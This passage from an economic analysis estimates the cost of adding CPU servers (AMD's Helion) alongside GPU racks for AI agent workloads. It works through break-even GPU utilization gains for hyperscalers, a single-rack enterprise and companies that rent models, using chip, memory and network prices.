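The starting utilization matters as much as the size of the increase. Raising utilization by ten percentage points is worth $2.5 million on a $5 million rack that starts at 20%, but only about $0.6 million on one that starts at 80%.

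An operator that doesn't need more output can still save money if it was about to buy more GPUs. Six racks at 50% utilization do the same work as five at 60%. Avoiding the sixth rack saves $5 million, or $1 million for each of the other five, the same budget as before. An operator with one rack and no unmet demand saves nothing, because it can't return a sixth of a rack.

### What do the parts cost?

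AMD lists the 256-core EPYC 9996 at $14,904 per chip for orders of 1,000, enough to fill almost eight CPU-only Helion racks at 128 chips each. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and small ones may pay more.

Memory probably costs more than the processors. Each chip has 16 memory channels, and one 64-gigabyte module in each would provide about a terabyte, or 4 gigabytes per core. Counterpoint Research (2026) put the price of such a module at $927 in the first quarter of 2026 and expected it to reach $1,500 in the third. At $927 per module, the memory for one CPU costs almost exactly as much as the chip, and at $1,500 it costs $24,000.

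Even $1,500 may be too low for a purchase made now. In July, Counterpoint Research (2026) expected third-quarter memory prices to rise faster than it had first forecast. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that prices will rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, which would bring a $1,500 module to $1,650 to $1,725.

SHI's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180L* gives a list price of $2,768 for an 800 Gb/s network card. This card is a stand-in for AMD's, which seems to have no public price. The switches that would connect these cards also seem to have no public price.

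| Part | For one CPU | For a full rack of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 | $14,904 | $1.91 million |
| 16 memory modules at $1,500 | $24,000 | $3.07 million |
| One 800 Gb/s network card | $2,768 | $0.35 million |
| Total | $41,672 | $5.33 million |

With this much memory, the parts for a full Helion rack would cost about as much as Mujtaba's estimate for a whole Helios rack. The total leaves out motherboards, storage, switches, cooling equipment and the manufacturer's profit, but it also assumes no discounts on the chips. An operator could save $12,000 per CPU by halving the memory, while agents that need a lot of memory would raise the cost. DeepSeek's sandbox installation has about 8 gigabytes per core, twice the amount assumed here.

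Electricity adds less, roughly $3,300 per CPU over four years of constant use, or 8% of the price of the parts. This assumes 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and about 940 watts per CPU, the earlier estimate for a liquid-cooled rack.

An operator without liquid cooling may also have to pay for a second rack. AMD rates each EPYC 9996 at 600 watts, so 128 of them need 76.8 kilowatts, not counting memory or networking. That is more than the 60 kilowatts EconoTimes gives for a whole air-cooled rack.

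### A share of a rack can fit the budget

At $41,672 per CPU, a budget of $1.0 million to $1.1 million buys 24 to 26 CPUs, and $0.2 million buys four. Whether either number is enough depends on the agents.

The earlier estimates, based on Choi and colleagues' measurements, were about 12 CPU cores per GPU for coding tools and 72 for heavy document retrieval, if each GPU serves 32 agents at once. The costs for the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack are as follows.

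| CPUs bought for one Helios rack | Number | Cost of parts | Rise in useful GPU output needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for coding tools | 4 | $0.17 million | 3.3% | 50% to 51.7% |
| Enough for heavy retrieval | 21 | $0.88 million | 17.5% | 50% to 58.8% |
| Enough for one CPU per GPU | 54 | $2.25 million | 45% | 50% to 72.5% |

The last two columns use a Helios price of $5 million. The first two rows provide enough cores for GPUs running at full capacity, so an operator whose GPUs never exceed 60% of capacity could buy about two fifths fewer cores. Even so, the parts for one CPU per GPU would cost more than twice what a rise in GPU use from 50% to 60% justifies. Lian Jye Su expects the industry to reach that ratio eventually.

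The missing parts could change the result for retrieval. If they raised the price of each CPU by 50%, $1.0 million would buy only 16 CPUs, or 57 cores per GPU. That would be enough for retrieval at 60% of GPU capacity, but not at full capacity, which requires 72 cores per GPU.

The table gives the gain an operator needs, which may be more than it can get. If Helios has 96-core host CPUs, they may already be enough for coding tools, and an added cost of even $0.17 million would be too much. For heavy retrieval, however, the cores left after the operator reserves four to eight per GPU for inference could keep the GPUs only 22 to 28% utilized. Raising utilization from 28% to 50% would increase output by 79%. That gain justifies spending $3.9 million on CPUs, and their parts cost less than a quarter of that.

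This result depends heavily on which CPUs Helios contains, so a buyer should find that out before comparing prices. Converge Digest's list of AMD chips suggests the 96-core version, but Mujtaba says Helios has 256-core CPUs. If Mujtaba is right, Helios already has 64 cores per GPU, and its host CPUs could support heavy retrieval at 78 to 83% GPU utilization. If the GPUs were only 50% utilized for a reason other than a CPU shortage, such as a lack of requests, extra CPUs would not help.

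### How the network could erode the savings

Fitting 800 Gb/s network cards to the 21 CPUs that heavy retrieval needs would cost about $58,000, only 7% of the parts budget. According to AMD's Helios brochure, a rack can have up to three 800 Gb/s links per GPU, or 216 in total, so 21 more would be a modest addition.

Lost utilization could cost more than the equipment. If GPU utilization starts at 50%, each percentage point gained is worth 2% of the Helios rack's price, or $100,000 to $110,000. Suppose separate CPU racks should have raised utilization to 60%, but poor routing makes the GPUs rebuild so many KV caches that it reaches only 58%. The operator loses $200,000 to $220,000 of value, enough to buy more than 70 network cards. Spending a little more on a good router may therefore cost less than going without one.

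Storing KV caches in the CPU rack would cost more, so the analysts' warning applies here too, but the extra cost is hard to estimate without a public price for the switches.

### What if the CPUs sit idle half the time?

CPU utilization doesn't appear in the break-even rule. It matters because it determines how many CPUs the operator has to buy.

If bursts of tool calls force the operator to leave half its CPU capacity idle on average, it needs twice as many cores for the same work. Coding tools then need seven CPUs instead of four, and heavy retrieval needs 41 instead of 21. The parts cost $0.29 million for coding and $1.71 million for retrieval, so GPU output must rise by 5.8% and 34%, respectively, to pay for them. If GPU utilization starts at 50%, it must reach 52.9% for coding and 67.1% for retrieval. A gain of ten percentage points would still pay for the coding CPUs but no longer for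 the retrieval ones.

The company can run batch jobs on the idle half of the CPUs. If those jobs would otherwise have run on new servers, the company should charge half of the CPUs' cost to them. The agents' share then returns to roughly what it was before. This works only if the batch jobs can wait when a burst of tests arrives.

Keeping CPUs in use longer than GPUs also helps justify the added cost. An operator that replaces its GPUs after four years and its CPUs after six can spend 50% more on CPUs, because the fair comparison is cost per year. With these hypothetical lifetimes, the $1.0 million budget becomes $1.5 million, minus the cost of two more years of electricity and maintenance.

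### Can existing servers do the work?

Many companies own general-purpose servers with spare cores. If those servers can run the agents' tools, a company can get some of the benefit of separation without buying a CPU rack. 박 reports that AMD itself promotes Helion as a way to keep existing infrastructure and add AI where needed.

The right comparison is then between the new rack and the old servers. Suppose that connecting the old servers costs $0.1 million and raises GPU utilization from 50% to 58%, while a share of a Helion rack would raise it to 60%. The system with the old servers costs $5.1 million, so the extra output justifies

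$5.1 million × (60 ÷ 58 − 1) ≈ $0.18 million

on top of the $0.1 million. The operator should therefore pay at most about $0.28 million for the Helion share. Compared with doing nothing, it would have seemed worth up to $1.0 million.

The same test applies to every cheaper fix, including better scheduling, an approximate search index and GPU servers with more host cores. Chung and colleagues estimate that 16 more virtual cores add 1.5% to the rent of an eight-GPU server. That is a demanding standard, because a rise from 50% to 50.75% would pay for the cores. Spare cores on old servers have a cost if the company would otherwise switch the servers off or use them for something else.

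### A hyperscaler with many concurrent agents

A hyperscaler is most likely to meet the break-even condition. It serves enough agents to keep both CPUs and GPUs busy, and it is usually still buying GPUs, so any gain lets it postpone a purchase. Its large pool of CPUs also needs a smaller share of spare cores to handle bursts in demand.

Running more racks lowers the cost per rack most for software and staff. Suppose that building and running the router, monitoring and recovery software costs $1 million a year for four years. Across 64 Helios racks, that is $62,500 per rack, or 1.25% of the rack's price, and raising utilization from 50% to 50.6% would cover it. An operator with one Helios rack would spend the same $4 million on software and would have to raise utilization from 50% to 90% to cover it, not counting the cost of CPUs.

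Hyperscalers may also pay less for memory. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports, citing TrendForce, that long-term agreements cap prices on nearly half of all purchases of DRAM, the type of memory in servers. North American cloud companies signed such agreements and then ordered more server modules, which helped raise contract prices in the third quarter.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total capital spending is expected to rise by 50% in 2027, so if both estimates are right, spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9%. The 131 terabytes of memory in a CPU rack could instead be put to other uses, such as storing larger KV caches beside the GPUs.

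An operator short of electricity can apply the break-even rule in kilowatts instead of dollars. The 21 CPUs for heavy retrieval would draw about 20 kilowatts. If a Helios rack drew 200 kilowatts (a hypothetical figure), the CPUs would need to raise GPU output by about 10% to justify the power they use.

### An enterprise with one mixed rack

A company that buys Helion's all-in-one version has to decide how many CPU servers to include, since a separate rack for at most 16 GPUs would make little sense.

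Suppose the rack costs $1 million, another invented price. A rise from 50% to 60% then justifies spending at most $200,000. The company will probably pay more for memory than a hyperscaler does. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that a third-party seller was asking $23,811 for 512 gigabytes of registered memory, the type that servers use. The same memory once cost $4,200. The $23,811 retail price is about twice as much per gigabyte as that of a $1,500 module, though a company that buys complete servers might pay less.

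At the retail price, a terabyte costs about $47,600 and each CPU with its memory costs $62,500, so the budget covers three. If the earlier estimates apply to this smaller GPU, coding tools for all 16 would need 192 cores. One extra CPU would be more than enough, and it would pay for itself if utilization rose from 50% to 53.1%. Heavy retrieval would need five CPUs, and utilization would have to reach 65.6% to cover their cost.

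Low demand is the harder problem for this buyer. Its GPUs may be idle because employees have gone home, and extra CPUs wouldn't change that. Thomas says one purpose of Helion's router is to send difficult requests to outside models, which would leave the company's own GPUs with even less work. If nobody needs the additional output, the company should buy fewer GPUs.

An advantage of CPU servers is that they can also run ordinary business software. Knight (2026), in *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*, reports that customers of Oxide, which sells complete racks of servers, can use the same machines for agents and older applications. Oxide's chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, argues that companies above a certain scale will want to own their computers, partly to keep their data in-house. Oxide raised $445 million in October to expand rack production, so it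 has an obvious interest in that argument. Still, if older applications used half of the extra CPU's time, the agents' share of its cost would fall to about $31,000, and a rise from 50% to 51.6% would cover it.

A company's building may not be able to support a larger purchase. Udinmwen's article suggests that Helion could be too much for traditional data centers, and a company that has to install liquid cooling for one rack must include that expense in the added cost.

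### A company that rents its models

A company that owns no GPUs and calls a model through an API (a connection to another company's service) gains nothing directly from higher GPU utilization. Under the break-even rule, its budget for raising utilization is zero because it spends nothing on GPU systems. Idle GPUs are the supplier's concern, and the company's agents already run apart from the model.

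A customer buying tokens would benefit only if the supplier passed on the savings. If GPUs accounted for half the price of a token, getting 20% more output from the same GPUs could lower that price by about 8%, before counting the cost of any CPUs. Higher costs do reach customers. Counterpoint Research lists Amazon's GPU services among the products whose prices have risen because of expensive memory.

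This company should therefore find the cheapest place to run its tools. The choice hardly matters for light agents. Hosting Sreenivasa's customer-service agents, for example, cost only a few percent as much as their tokens. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens and $30,000 on hosting can save at most $30,000 by changing its hardware, while cutting its token use by 5% would save $50,000.

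Agents that compile code all day may justify owning CPUs. At the small buyer's price of $62,500, spread over four years, a 256-core CPU with its memory costs about 0.7 cents per core-hour if every core is always busy, 1.4 cents at half use and 3.5 cents at 20% use. A company can add its costs for the rest of the server, electricity and staff, then compare the total with its cloud bill. Burke and colleagues report that Amazon expects hardware prices to make more customers consider the cloud. Renting by the hour is likely to remain the better choice for a company whose sandboxes are mostly idle.
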